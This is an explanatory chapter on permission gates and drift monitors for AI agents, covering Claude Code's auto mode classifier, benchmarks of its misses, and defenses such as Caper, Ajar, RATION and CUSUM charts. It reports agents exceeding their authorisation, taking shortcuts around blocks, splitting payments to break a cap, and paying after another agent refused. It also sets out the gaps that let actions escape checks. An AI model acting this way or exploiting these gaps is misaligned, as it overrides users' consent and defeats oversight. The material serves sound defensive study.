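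People don't always agree on what a request covers. For *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three people with security expertise labeled whether an action was allowed in many situations, and all three agreed in 93% of them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), human and automated judgments about overreach matched 97% of the time. They differed because the automated judge treated information from the context as within the agent's scope, while the human read the request more narrowly. Some of a gate's measured errors in borderline cases will therefore be disagreements about the correct label.

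### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is an unusually well-documented gate of this kind. It is now the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). It sorts actions into three tiers:

- *Tier 1* covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, and actions that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of those rules.
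- *Tier 2* covers edits to files inside the project folder. These go ahead without a check because the user can review them in the project's version history.
- *Tier 3* covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. A classifier, here a language model that answers "block" or "allow", examines each of these actions before it runs.

Users and companies can also forbid certain actions or require the system to ask first. These rules apply before the classifier, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Auto mode also doesn't automatically approve writes to certain protected locations, according to a separate page of the documentation.

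The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as deleting data irreversibly, disabling logs or searching for usable credentials. The classifier checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user said. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

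The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single word and has instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass this stage run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the same model re-examines the same material, reasoning step by step before it answers. Only an action that fails both stages is blocked. This saves computation because most actions never need the slower examination.

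### What the classifier receives

In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by including a claim that the user had already approved the action. This precaution is sensible, given that Jiang and Tang's agent booked a forbidden flight "as an exception".

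Anthropic also removed tool results, such as the text of a web page, from the classifier's input. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, and a classifier that never receives it can't follow them. A separate filter scans tool results for such instructions before the agent reads them.

Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A gate needs the user's messages because they are the evidence of what the user agreed to.

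The restriction makes requests like "cancel my job" harder to check. The classifier can detect that the user never mentioned the job number in the agent's command, but without access to the cluster's reply, it can't determine who owns the job or whether the agent invented the number. After an outside red-team test, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

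Authorisation is also harder to check when an agent passes part of its task to a second agent. The first agent's instructions then appear where the user's messages would normally be, so everything the first agent asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the classifier can still compare the assignment with the user's own words. It runs the classifier again when the second agent finishes, and adds a warning to the results if the classifier finds a problem.

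### What follows a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

False alarms are tolerable because the agent can try something else after a block, so each one usually adds just one extra attempt. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous and the gate has the 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's March test. By the formula for precision, only about 17% of its blocks would be correct. If every block ended the session, users would soon turn the gate off. With a limit of twenty blocks, false alarms alone would reach the limit only after about 5,000 actions.

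But a denial may also lead an agent to try a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents took the most shortcuts when the official route was blocked. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an upload to a company drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this too and asked the user what to do. The limit on repeated denials matters because an agent that keeps trying will eventually propose something the classifier wrongly allows.

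### The error rates Anthropic measured

In March, Anthropic measured a classifier's false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorized. It also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
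|---|---|---|---|
| **After stage one** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **After both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two can only release actions that stage one has flagged, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, stage one would stop 850, and stage two would release 810 of them. Out of 100 overeager actions, stage one would stop about 93, and stage two would wrongly release about 10. The signal detection measure *d'* rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, so adding stage two makes the monitor better at distinguishing harmless from overeager actions, as well as more permissive.

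The 17% is 9 of 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward. It therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The user had not mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new action.

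The difficulty is in determining how much the user's words authorise. A longer list of dangerous commands would not help, because the classifier already identifies the command as dangerous. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The refund agent would make a similar mistake if it treated "refund this customer" as consent to refund every order the customer has placed. The gate could compare the order number and amount in the request with those in the payment. If the manager gave neither, the gate could prompt the manager for them. This check is easier for refunds than for coding, where users seldom list the files and branches they have in mind.

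### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts about deleting branches and stored files, canceling jobs and restarting services. The prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many targets it could cover and how much damage a mistake could do.

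A fixed rule determines which targets the user authorised. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development queue, the authorised jobs are those that belong to that user, ticket and queue. There are also similar jobs under other owners or ticket numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in isolated test environments and took 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled each action by comparing it with the rule, and a human reviewer agreed with Opus's labels on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

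| | All actions | Examined by the classifier | Never reached the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unauthorized, blocked** | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| **Unauthorized, allowed** | 115 | 64 | 51 |
| **Authorized, blocked** | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| **Authorized, allowed** | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| **Miss rate** | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| **False alarm rate** | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

The middle column is the most worrying. The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorized actions it examined and 32% of the authorized ones, so overall its verdicts did not distinguish between them. Among the job cancellations it examined, however, it blocked a larger share of unauthorized actions (15 of 30) than of authorized ones (6 of 17).

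The classifier may have reacted to how drastic a command looked rather than whose property it affected. It missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the prompt named a single target, but 77.6% when the prompt covered the widest range. Ji and colleagues warn that the mix of tasks explains part of this trend, which is weaker within single tasks. In high-risk environments, the classifier blocked more unauthorized actions, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

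The gate improved the final results only slightly. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no gate.

### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The miss rates come from different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected actions in which an agent accidentally overreached during ordinary work and people noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side. Anthropic had warned that the classifier could fail under these conditions. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, names ambiguous requests and missing knowledge of the environment as reasons auto mode might allow a risky action.

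The two datasets also label actions differently. Anthropic's set contains actions that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so a person had to find each one objectionable. AmPermBench counts any action that affects a target outside the authorised set as a violation, even if a user might not have minded it. This stricter definition is reasonable for testing authorisation, but it adds subtle cases.

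93 of AmPermBench's 253 actions never reached the classifier, because the agent achieved the same result by a route that the gate exempts from checking. Of these, 51 were unauthorised. The agent used the tools it had and was not trying to evade the gate.

The classifier never examined 51 of the 142 unauthorized actions, and this coverage gap alone could raise the miss rate from 17% to 47%. If the classifier had missed only 17% of the 91 it did examine, or about 15, the gate would still have missed about 66 of the 142. The rest of the increase to 81% comes from harder cases and stricter labels, whose effects these data can't separate.

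Neither figure predicts how often auto mode will fail for a particular user. A developer who gives precise instructions in a personal project will probably see fewer misses than AmPermBench suggests, and one who says "tidy this up" on shared servers may see a miss rate above 17%. The AmPermBench results also come from one agent model and an April version of a classifier that Anthropic has since changed.

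The refund shop should include actions its gate never examined when it calculates the gate's miss rate. If the gate checks payments but not store credit, and an agent issues store credit without authorisation, that counts as a miss even though the classifier made no error.

### Does the gate beat human approval?

In August 2026, Anthropic argued that auto mode is safer than a typical user's manual approval. The argument has four premises, of which the third is implicit:

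1. Users approve requests out of habit, so manual approval stops few dangerous commands.
2. When people and the classifier judge the same dangerous commands, the classifier stops far more.
3. The people and commands in that test resemble real users and real dangers.
4. In real use, auto mode sessions contain less serious harm than manually approved ones.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weak evidence that they approve out of habit, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence.

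Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which was never run.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests after seeing too many. But fatigue can't explain the low rate at the start, so people shown fewer requests might still miss most of the dangerous commands.

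*The same commands.* Anthropic's published counts imply the following table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

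Anthropic has not published how many harmless commands the classifier or the testers refused in this study, so the comparison lacks a false alarm rate. This matters because a gate that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. The 0.4% from March suggests that the classifier doesn't block indiscriminately, but that figure comes from other commands and an earlier version.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the code. Developers whose own work is at stake would probably read more carefully, but they would need to catch 6.5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

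A more serious limitation is that the study used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the actions auto mode misses typically involve unclear consent. The study therefore didn't test an advantage that users have in these cases. Someone who says "cancel my job" knows which job is theirs and may recognize a wrong job number immediately, while the classifier has no list of who owns each job. Ji and colleagues did not include human reviewers, so nobody has yet compared people and the classifier on ambiguous requests.

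Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model rated how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had requested the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

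Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people may prefer manual approval for risky work, which would produce more harm whichever mode they used. Comparing only flagged sessions can also distort the result, because the share with serious harm depends on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all 24 in both groups, but flagged 1,000 sessions in total under auto mode and only 381 under manual approval, the shares would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. A fair comparison would randomly assign users to a mode and examine all sessions, or a random sample of them.

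Independent replication of the tester study would be valuable because Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. The programmer Simon Willison predicts a disaster in coding-agent security, though he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" (Willison, 2026). He asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results in the same announcement, and the tester study needs it just as much.

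There is strong evidence that the classifier stops more clearly dangerous commands than people who approve requests out of habit do, but the evidence does not show that it does better than an attentive user who knows the project. Anthropic largely accepts this. In March it said auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

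### Showing the approver what an action does

The classifier's task is hard partly because reading a command may not be enough to tell what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another a configuration file makes it delete the source code and its history.

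Their system, Caper, runs each command before deciding on it:

1. It saves the state of an isolated environment without network access.
2. It runs the command there and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It writes a short report of the effects, such as changed files, attempts to connect to the internet and passwords read.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state. Otherwise it restores the old one and tells the agent why.

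Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote important files. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The dangerous tasks ended in harm 62.7% of the time with auto mode and 7.8% with Caper. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe twins, and Caper in 1.0%. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks with more varied dangers, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, 6.7% with Caper and 19.7% with no approval at all.

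Without the effects report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When it received a model's prediction of the effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked the same share of safe twins. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by letting the approver recognize harmless commands. Without this evidence, a strict approver can avoid harm only by refusing much of the legitimate work.

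These results don't measure auto mode as Anthropic deploys it, because Caper and auto mode's classifier both ran on an OpenAI model and the agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model. Wu and colleagues also built the benchmark that contains the twins, on which their system has its largest advantage. In a more closely matched comparison, they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper. Harm occurred in 10.0% of the SABER tasks with Caper and 14.8% with the built-in classifier. On the dangerous tasks with twins, the rates were 6.9% and 62.7%.

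An effects report can also contain text from files, so an attacker might plant instructions there for the approver. This reopens a channel that Anthropic had closed, and neither benchmark tests for such an attack. Caper also can't undo effects outside its isolated environment, so it disables the network. The refund agent can't send a payment as a test, but the shop could calculate what would change and show the approver "240 euros to an account not on this order".

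The approver still has to judge whether the people involved consented. A report can show that a command would delete a colleague's branch, but not whether the user and the colleague had agreed to delete it.

### Measuring what a gate would allow

A gate may look safe only because the agent never proposed anything bad. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how a gate responds to actions the agent could have proposed. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a letter from the landlord and adjust the rent, which requires changing scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. The agent could use the same tool to redirect payment 6, a music subscription, to a stranger's account. A gate that approves tools by name would allow both changes.

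Ajar replays the correct steps of a task and, at different points, asks the gate about calls the task needs and calls it doesn't. Each unneeded call has a weight for the harm it could do:

| Unneeded call | Weight | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible, affects only the user's own data** | 1 | Read the wrong order record |
| **Reversible, affects someone else** | 3 | Put another customer's order on hold |
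| **Irreversible, affects only the user's own data** | 9 | Delete the shop's case notes |
| **Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money** | 27 | Pay an unknown account |

The main measure, *over-privilege leakage*, is the total weight of the unneeded calls that the gate allows, divided by the total weight of all unneeded calls. If Ajar offers the four calls in the table, their weights add up to 40. A gate that allows only the first two calls has a leakage of 4/40, or 10%, and one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27/40, or 67.5%. A gate that blocks everything has zero leakage, so Ajar also measures *sufficiency*, the share of needed calls that the gate allows.

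Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from 97 office, travel and banking tasks. Auto mode's leakage, weighted by harm, was 0.30, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for four other defenses in their standard configurations. Approving the right tools by name, without checking what the agent does with them, would give a leakage of 0.36. Without the weighting, auto mode's leakage was 0.54, so the calls it let through tended to be the less harmful ones.

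Auto mode interfered less with legitimate work than most of the others. It reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.4 percentage points, while the other four reduced it by 0 to 46 points, depending on the defense and its model. A defense called Progent caused no reduction with the stronger of two models, and its leakage was only 0.10, so keeping interference low doesn't necessarily require high leakage.

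The comparison is slightly uneven. Auto mode isn't available as separate software, so the researchers told Claude Code through its system prompt to make each call and recorded whether auto mode blocked it. The results exclude calls the agent declined to make, and auto mode has no sufficiency score. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, which fits its design of treating the user's words as evidence of consent.

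An action can also be unneeded without being unauthorised. An agent that checks the account balance while adjusting the rent does something the task doesn't require, but few users would object. Leakage therefore doesn't measure how often unauthorised actions are missed. The benchmark's own checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the other 73% depend on Ajar's rules for what a task needs.

In three runs on identical input, auto mode's leakage stayed between 0.30 and 0.31, but any two runs gave the same verdict on only 95% to 96% of individual calls. A different verdict on the same action therefore does not necessarily mean that the gate's standard has changed.

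## Detecting slow change in a stream of decisions

A gate checks each action against a rule or a request, so it can't show that this week's decisions differ from those of three months ago. In the earlier example, the refund agent's wrongful approvals rose from 10 a day to 20 when it became lenient. Each of the 20 looks like an ordinary mistake. The change is visible only in the totals, so a monitor has to track them over time.

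The daily approval rate is the easiest series to follow, although a rise in it doesn't prove leniency. It is hard to detect a rise early without raising an alarm at every chance fluctuation.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

Even if the agent never changes, its approval rate varies from day to day. With 500 decisions a day and a long-run rate of 78%, the daily rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) ≈ 1.85 percentage points.

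A *fixed control limit* raises an alarm when the rate is more than a set distance from a fixed baseline, usually three standard deviations. For the refund agent, the upper limit is 83.6%. If the agent doesn't change, the rate still exceeds this limit by chance on about one day in 740.

If the approval rate drifts up by 0.1 percentage points a day, the expected rate reaches the limit after about 56 days. The first alarm usually comes sooner, because random variation can push one day's rate over the limit while the expected rate is still below it. On average, the first alarm comes after about 29 days, when the expected rate is 80.9%.

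The shop could instead compare each day with the average of the previous 30 days. This rolling baseline adjusts to seasons and new products without any work, but it also adjusts to the drift. The days in the window lie 15.5 days back on average, so the baseline trails the current rate by only 1.55 points. After 100 days the agent approves 88% of requests, and the gap is still 1.55 points. An unusually high day would still trigger an alarm about once every two months, but the chance of an alarm doesn't grow as the drift continues. A reviewer who compared the flagged day with the rest of the month would probably dismiss the alarm.

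With a fixed baseline, the gap after 100 days is 10 points. But a fixed baseline becomes outdated when the shop changes its return policy or starts selling different goods. The shop should then set a new baseline, but only after people have reviewed a sample of the decisions behind it. Resetting the baseline automatically every month would bring back the original problem, because the gap could never exceed about 3 points.

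The standard deviation also needs checking against real data. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of approval, but weekend customers may send different requests from weekday customers. If the actual standard deviation of the daily rate is 2.5 points, a limit of 83.6% produces a false alarm about every 76 days instead of every 740.

### Adding up small excesses

A fixed limit judges each day separately, so ten slightly high days in a row count for nothing. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the small excesses together. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the approval rate on day *t* and *μ* is the baseline, the monitor starts with a sum of zero and updates it every day:

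*S<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x<sub>t</sub>* − *μ* − *k*).

It raises an alarm when *S<sub>t</sub>* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* is a small amount subtracted every day so that the sum tends to fall back to zero when the agent hasn't changed. Because the sum can't go below zero, a run of low days can't cancel a later rise.

A common choice for *k* is half the shift that the monitor should detect quickly. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the shop would set *k* to 0.93 points. A threshold of 8.8 points then gives about as many false alarms as the fixed limit. The table shows the same drift of 0.1 point a day, without random variation so that the arithmetic is easier to follow.

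| Day | Approval rate | Rate minus 78% minus 0.93 points | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 78.5% | −0.43 | 0 |
| **10** | 79.0% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| **15** | 79.5% | 0.57 | 1.92 |
| **20** | 80.0% | 1.07 | 6.27 |
| **22** | 80.2% | 1.27 | 8.71 |
| **23** | 80.3% | 1.37 | 10.08 (alarm) |

For the first nine days the drift is smaller than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. The sum then grows faster each day and passes the threshold on day 23, when the approval rate is still more than three points below the fixed limit. With random variation included, the alarm comes after about 20 days on average.

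The last day the sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began. The shop can check whether anyone updated the model or edited its instructions around that time. For a slow drift the estimate is late, here by nine days, so the search should start from an earlier date.

A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects falls. The shop needs both sums because the agent that became worse at telling valid requests from invalid ones approved fewer requests than before.

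A CUSUM can still miss slow drift if its baseline is rolling. It would detect this drift, because the gap of 1.55 points is larger than the allowance of 0.93. If approvals drifted at half the speed, the gap would be 0.78 points, which is below the allowance, and the sum would keep falling back to zero however long the drift continued.

The method also works on single cases. Suppose reviewers re-decide a sample of approvals every day, and the shop wants to know when the wrongful share has risen from 2.6% to 4.9%. For each finding, the monitor divides its probability at the higher rate by its probability at the lower rate and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. A wrongful approval adds ln(4.9/2.6), or 0.63, and a correct one subtracts 0.024, so one wrongful approval outweighs about 26 correct ones. This version takes more work than counting approvals, but a change in the customers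 is less likely to distort its result.

### Measuring false alarms and delay together

The usual measure for comparing such charts is the *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm. It should be long when the agent hasn't changed, because any alarm is then false, and short after a change, when it measures the delay in detection. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison requires charts with the same average run length when nothing has changed. The figures below are approximate, assume normally distributed daily rates, and include only alarms for a rise.

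| | Fixed limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 740 days | 740 days |
| **Sudden rise of 1.85 points** | 44 days | 10 days |
| **Sudden rise of 5.56 points** | 2 days | 2.5 days |
| **Drift of 0.1 point a day** | 29 days | 20 days |

The CUSUM is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for large jumps. A shop can run both, but it will get more false alarms. Detecting the drift nine days sooner matters more than it may seem to, because the number of additional approvals per day keeps rising. If all of them were wrongful, the agent would make about 105 wrongful approvals in 20 days and 218 in 29.

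For the fixed limit, the average run length without change is one divided by the daily false alarm rate. The chance that a CUSUM raises an alarm on a given day depends on the preceding days, so the average run length describes it better than a daily rate.

Even when false alarms average 740 days apart, the chance of at least one within a year is about 39%. The average also depends on an accurate baseline. If the shop estimates the baseline from 30 days of decisions, the standard error is about 0.34 points. An estimate that is too low by that much reduces the CUSUM's average time between false alarms from 740 days to about 190.

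### Reporting a range instead of an alarm

A monitor can also report a range of plausible values for the agent's approval rate and let people decide how to respond. After 30 days, for example, it might report a range of 77.3% to 78.7%. Researchers have developed such monitors mainly to check fairness, such as whether a bank approves loans equally often for two groups, but the statistics apply to any approval rate.

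Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, model decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may change, and define two guarantees. With an error probability of 5%, they are:

- *Pointwise soundness*: at any single moment, the range has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value.
- *Uniform soundness*: there is at least a 95% chance that the range contains the true value at every moment, from the first decision onward.

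The difference matters because people check a monitor repeatedly. A pointwise range has a small chance of being wrong at each look, and over an endless run it will almost surely be wrong at some point. Suppose the shop investigates whenever the 95% range excludes 78%, and the agent never changes. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one look, about 14% after five equally spaced looks at the growing record, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. The chance keeps growing with more looks, though more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each look reuses the earlier data.

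The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks. If the shop looks every day for a year, each range may be wrong with a probability of 0.05/365. This widens the margin after 30 days from 0.66 points to 1.29. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, obtain uniform ranges with more refined tools from the mathematics of fair games. These ranges still always contain the pointwise ones, so the stronger guarantee makes them less precise. Their monitors took less than a millisecond to process each observation, so computing time is not an obstacle.

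A pointwise range is enough for an audit on a date fixed in advance. If a manager watches a dashboard and acts as soon as something looks wrong, the range has to be uniformly sound. A uniformly sound range limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas a CUSUM will eventually raise one.

### When the decider itself changes

A monitor that uses a uniform range can react too slowly even when the range is valid, because many such monitors treat the decider as unchanging and average all decisions since the start. If the agent approves 78% of requests for 300 days and then 82.4% for the next 30, the overall average rises only to 78.4%.

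Cano and colleagues therefore distinguish the average so far from the current value. After 60 days of drift in the refund example, the average so far is about 81%, while the current rate is 84%. A monitor can calculate the average so far exactly by counting, but it has to estimate the current value, which requires an assumption about how the agent may change.

They illustrate this limit with a coin that lands on tails for an unknown number of tosses and then always on heads. While a monitor has seen only tails, it can't determine whether the long-run share of heads will be 0% or 100%. Similarly, no record of past refunds can guarantee how a vendor's next model will decide.

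A monitor can assume that every event reveals how much it changes the system. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) uses this assumption to estimate a fairness property's current value when the people affected change in response to the decisions. In its lending example, a borrower who repays gains one point of credit score, which raises the average of a group of *N* people by 1/*N*. The monitor can add up these known changes without knowing the bank's lending policy. The assumption fails for the refund shop because, if a vendor updates the agent's model, no event in the trace reveals how far the acceptance standard has moved.

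The shop could instead assume that the rate drifts by at most some amount, say 0.1 point a day, and use only recent decisions. The average of the last ten days has a 95% margin of about 1.15 points from chance and can differ from today's rate by up to 0.45 points from drift, for a total of 1.6. For the last 30 days, the figures are 0.66 and 1.45, for a total of 2.1. Tripling the data therefore makes the estimate of today's rate less precise. If the agent changes faster than the shop assumed, neither total is valid.

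An outside auditor may see the decisions but only some of the information behind them. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) covers this case, but assumes that the system doesn't change, that it has settled into its long-run behavior, and that the effect of its starting state fades at a known minimum rate. These assumptions may suit a stable lending system that has run for years. A drifting refund agent violates the first, so the auditor could not rely on the range the method produces.

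### Limits on running totals

Detecting some gradual harms doesn't require statistics, because the organization already knows how much is too much. The monitor can compare a running total with a fixed limit. For example, the shop might allow each customer at most 100 euros of goodwill credit in 90 days. An agent that gives the same customer 20 euros every week would reach the limit after five payments, even if each payment was well within the rules. A cap on the number of permissions would likewise stop an agent that gains one extra permission a month.

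Such a limit works only if all the agents that can pay a customer share one total. The gate must also count payments that are still being processed, since two agents that check a total of 90 euros at the same moment could each approve another 10. The limit should cover any 90-day period, because a limit per calendar quarter would let a customer collect 100 euros on 31 March and another 100 on 1 April.

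Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested what happens when a company limits total payments to a customer but nothing enforces the limit. A simulated customer opened five support tickets over twelve simulated days and asked for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Five agents with different roles, such as billing and retention, each handled one ticket. Each could pay the customer up to $20 without approval from the finance agent. The company's cap was $40 per customer per quarter, but the rule was in a handbook that the agents had to search for, and the payment software didn't check it.

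The researchers ran the simulation with each of ten language models, three times under mild pressure and three times under strong pressure. Strong pressure combined a demanding prompt, a performance dashboard and warnings from a manager.

| | Mild pressure | Strong pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs** | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Cap exceeded** | 22 | 26 | 48 |
| **Exceeded through individually permitted payments** | 21 | 26 | 47 |
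| **Average total paid** | $62.83 | $71.96 | |

In 47 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, at least two agents paid and no single payment was over $20. A gate that checked each payment against the $20 limit would have passed every payment in those 47 runs. In one run, three agents had already paid the customer a total of $40. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10, and the next agent read the new total and paid $15.

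Showing agents the total is not enough. In about two thirds of the runs that broke the cap, the agent whose payment crossed it could already see the earlier total. Only 12.5% of these agents had searched the policy, and only one mentioned the cap. Most of them probably knew how much the customer had received but not that a limit existed.

Strong pressure raised the share of runs with this kind of violation from 70% to 87%, though the size of the increase is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 3 to 30 points). Mild pressure also favored overpaying, because customer satisfaction rose automatically with larger payments, and checking the payment history once took six simulated minutes when the target for a whole ticket was six to ten. The experiment kept the cap out of view and made checking slow, so 80% is not an estimate of how often real companies overpay. But every model broke the cap, in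 33% to 100% of its runs.

The researchers then added a check of the shared total to the payment software, so that it rejects any payment that would break the cap. As expected, no total exceeded $40 in 20 new runs with one model. However, agents found another way around the rules. After the finance agent had rejected a request from one role, another role paid the same compensation on its own authority. The total stayed under the cap, but the payment overrode a refusal. A limit on the total therefore bounds the loss but does not show that each payment was authorized.

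### A limit that loosens when the agent reaches it

For many quantities, nobody knows the right limit in advance. A complicated refund may need 30 tool calls where a simple one needs 6, so a strict cap would stop legitimate work. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor with both hard and soft limits, mainly to stop attacks in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

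Hard limits come from the user's request, such as "send at most two emails", and the monitor blocks any action that would break them. Soft limits cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each soft limit is normally set at the 95th percentile of earlier runs of similar tasks. If the agent exceeds one, the monitor holds the next action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half.

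The limit is soft because it rises after each interruption. If it didn't, the monitor would hold the same action again whenever the agent proposed it. Suppose the limit starts at 10 calls that change data and rises by half each time. The monitor interrupts the agent at its 11th call and raises the limit to 15, then interrupts it at the 16th and raises the limit to 22.5. The next interruptions come at the 23rd, 34th and 51st calls. After these five interruptions, the limit is about 76, or 7.6 times the original, so an agent that keeps going can make 75 calls with only five interruptions.

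This helps legitimate tasks that turn out to be long. By design, about 5% of normal runs exceed each soft limit, so with three limits the monitor would interrupt between 5% and 15% of normal runs at least once. Repeated interruptions at the same level would add little, because the agent has already had the chance to reconsider. But the schedule allows the same leeway to an agent that is following an attacker's instructions or is stuck in a loop. Du and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps restarting a service. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

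The benefit of the soft limits varied between tests. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without protection and 9.1% with the hard limits from the user's request. Adding a list of permitted tools reduced this to 5.9%, and adding the soft limits reduced it to 1.4%. The soft limits also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On a set of telecom tasks, they left the attack success rate unchanged at 6.4% and slightly increased task completion. The fixed rules thus provided most of the protection in both tests. Both tests compared using all the soft limits with using none, so they don't show whether raising a limit by half is better than raising it by a tenth or doubling it.

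For the refund agent, a loosening limit seems reasonable for reading records, where 76 calls instead of 10 would mostly waste time. It is a poor choice for payments, because the harm grows with every call and the shop may not get the money back. The shop should give payments a hard limit that interventions cannot raise. For actions of intermediate risk, it could allow two increases, to 2.25 times the original limit, and then require a person's approval. Du and colleagues also suggest passing such actions to the user when one is available.

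The monitor should record every increase. Otherwise, someone who counts only interventions may conclude that the agent is behaving better, when the monitor has only become more permissive.

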